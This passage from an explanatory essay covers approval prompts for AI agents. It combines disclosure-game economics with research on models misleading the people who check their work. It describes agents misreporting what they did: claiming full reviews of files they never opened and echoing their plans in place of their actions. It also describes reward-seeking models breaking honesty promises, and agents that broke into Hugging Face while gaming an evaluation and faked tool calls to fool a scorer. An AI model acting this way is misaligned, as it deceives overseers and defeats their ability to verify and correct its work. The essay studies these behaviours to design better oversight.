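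- The agent wants more caution for more dangerous actions, just not quite as much as the approver does. An agent that always wants "Allow" doesn't have even that much in common with the approver. Wolitzky notes that in such a yes-or-no case, words carry no information at all.
- Lying is free, but a company can check some of an agent's claims and penalise false ones.

Even an agent that only wants approval may give useful information when it compares alternatives. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants to sell one and doesn't care which. The seller therefore has no reason to lie about which is better, and in the example, telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A designer could likewise ask an agent for two ways to speed up customer searches and ask which is less hazardous. This works less well if the agent prefers one because it is easier.

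It can also help to have two models describe the same operation separately, with the approver refusing whenever the descriptions disagree. Each model's best way to win approval is then to describe the operation accurately, as long as the other is likely to do the same. But two copies of one model might both write "tidy up", and their agreement would be little evidence that the description is accurate.

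### When silence counts against the writer

The prospects are much better if the approver can verify what the agent claims. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because buyers can see a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently that year.

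Suppose a deletion is equally likely to take 10, 60 or 80 hours of work to repair. The agent has the correct figure and can either have software confirm it or say nothing. Its goal is to make the approver's estimate as low as possible.

1. If agents always said nothing, the approver would assume the average, 50 hours. An agent with a 10-hour deletion would do better by disclosing the figure.
2. Silence would then mean 60 or 80 hours, an average of 70, so an agent with a 60-hour deletion would disclose as well.
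3. Silence would now mean 80 hours, so an agent with an 80-hour deletion would gain nothing from it.

An approval prompt complicates this because the approver can only answer yes or no. Suppose the approver allows any deletion they expect to take less than 65 hours to repair. If every agent says nothing, the approver expects each repair to take 50 hours and allows every request. No agent has a reason to disclose anything, and the approver also allows the deletions that take 80 hours to repair.

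The approver can prevent this by deciding in advance to treat any deletion of undisclosed size as an 80-hour deletion. Agents with 10-hour or 60-hour deletions then have to disclose the figure to get approval, and the approver refuses 80-hour deletions whether or not the agent discloses the figure. A prompt that marks a command as high-risk whenever software can't inspect it applies the same policy.

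The policy also covers reports that are true but vague. Milgrom's sceptical buyer reads such a report from the salesman as the worst thing it could truthfully mean. An approver who did this would treat "Tidy up stale customer entries" as a permanent deletion. An agent that only planned to merge duplicate entries would then have a reason to say so.

For this to work with agents, four conditions have to hold:

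- **Someone can verify the claim.** Software can verify a row count much more easily than the purpose of a deletion.
- **The approver knows that the agent has the information or could get it.** Otherwise silence might only mean that the agent never looked. Treating "don't know" as the worst case gives the agent a reason to look.
- **Disclosure is cheap.** If counting the rows slowed down a busy database for an hour, agents with harmless deletions might not do it either.
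- **The approver really does assume the worst.**

People seem to have trouble interpreting omissions. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions.

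Approvers get little of that feedback when the damage from a deletion is discovered much later, so having software apply the rule and reject incomplete requests is safer. The software would also block harmless actions whenever the agent couldn't establish the facts.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. An agent's description usually contains both. In "Tidy up 41,200 stale entries", the number is verifiable, while "tidy up" and "stale" are closer to cheap talk.

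### What rewards do to wording

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether models drift towards wording that wins approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that imitates their ratings. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

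People approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the models' output after training, but the output was hardly more often correct. In one of the two story experiments, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in this work in their ICLR Blogposts post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program that graded the answers never saw the story, and the model in training saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they gave the full story to both the grader and the model, and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the experiments and didn't repeat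 the part with human judges. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The faulty grader could reward an answer only for sounding right, much like an approver who sees only the agent's description. When the critics cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell and the original pattern didn't return, so hiding the story was not enough to make that model misleading.

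More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, OpenAI's o3, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then worked on coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

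The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents said the grader rewards finishing, and in 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the model believed about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

This supports the third premise, but it also supports the objection about honesty training, since the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty was to its advantage. But its honesty depended on that belief. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model may score well on honesty tests because it recognises them as tests. The o3 that OpenAI released had further training, so these figures don't apply to it.

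Yang and colleagues mention two cases that are closer to a change of wording. A model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judging model without making it more accurate. An assistant in another project began to claim that its answers were helpful or perfect, and its developers responded with a principle that it should not judge its own performance. But such assurances have limits. In one test, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

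### How honestly agents report their own work

Developers have begun to measure overclaiming by AI agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents it delegates work to) without verifying them. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

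Smyth and colleagues ran their own test, OverclaimBench, on 12 models. Each agent had to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report how it had scoped the review. The files always fitted in the model's context window. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

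| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

A rule against false claims of completeness would have caught 409 of the 622 misleading reports. It would have caught only 8 of Grok-4.6's 62, because that model usually didn't mention the files it hadn't read. If training penalised only false claims, other models could plausibly learn to omit unread files too. A required field for unread files, filled in by software from the record of the agent's actions, would deal with both the false claims and the omissions.

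The misleading reports also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because the researchers made the reviews long and demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. The agents were also reporting on finished work, so the results are only indirect evidence about how an agent words a request for approval.

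Smyth and colleagues didn't test why the agents overclaimed. One explanation they offer is that evaluators rate reports lower when agents admit gaps than when they claim to have done everything, in which case the agents would be writing to win approval. Another is that the training tasks were easy enough for models to do everything they reported, so training would never have taught them to distinguish doing the work from saying they had done it.

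Agents' false claims in ordinary coding sessions also tend to make their work look better than it was. Of 339 false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. But they found these claims by looking for cases where a user objected and the agent admitted fault, and users have less reason to object when an agent understates its success.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the more an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. A user who had approved the plan would find such a report reassuring. But the agent isn't necessarily seeking approval. It may write this way simply because the plan is still in its context.

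OpenAI has tried to train this behaviour away. Smyth and colleagues recount that the company attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The extra training may still have helped, since nobody tested the same models without it. But a model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not also admit that it skipped part of a tedious one.

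Some agents have falsified the record of their actions as well as their descriptions of them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, which the agents had expected the scorer to inspect. Checking an agent's prose against its actions therefore requires a record that separate software keeps and the agent can't alter.
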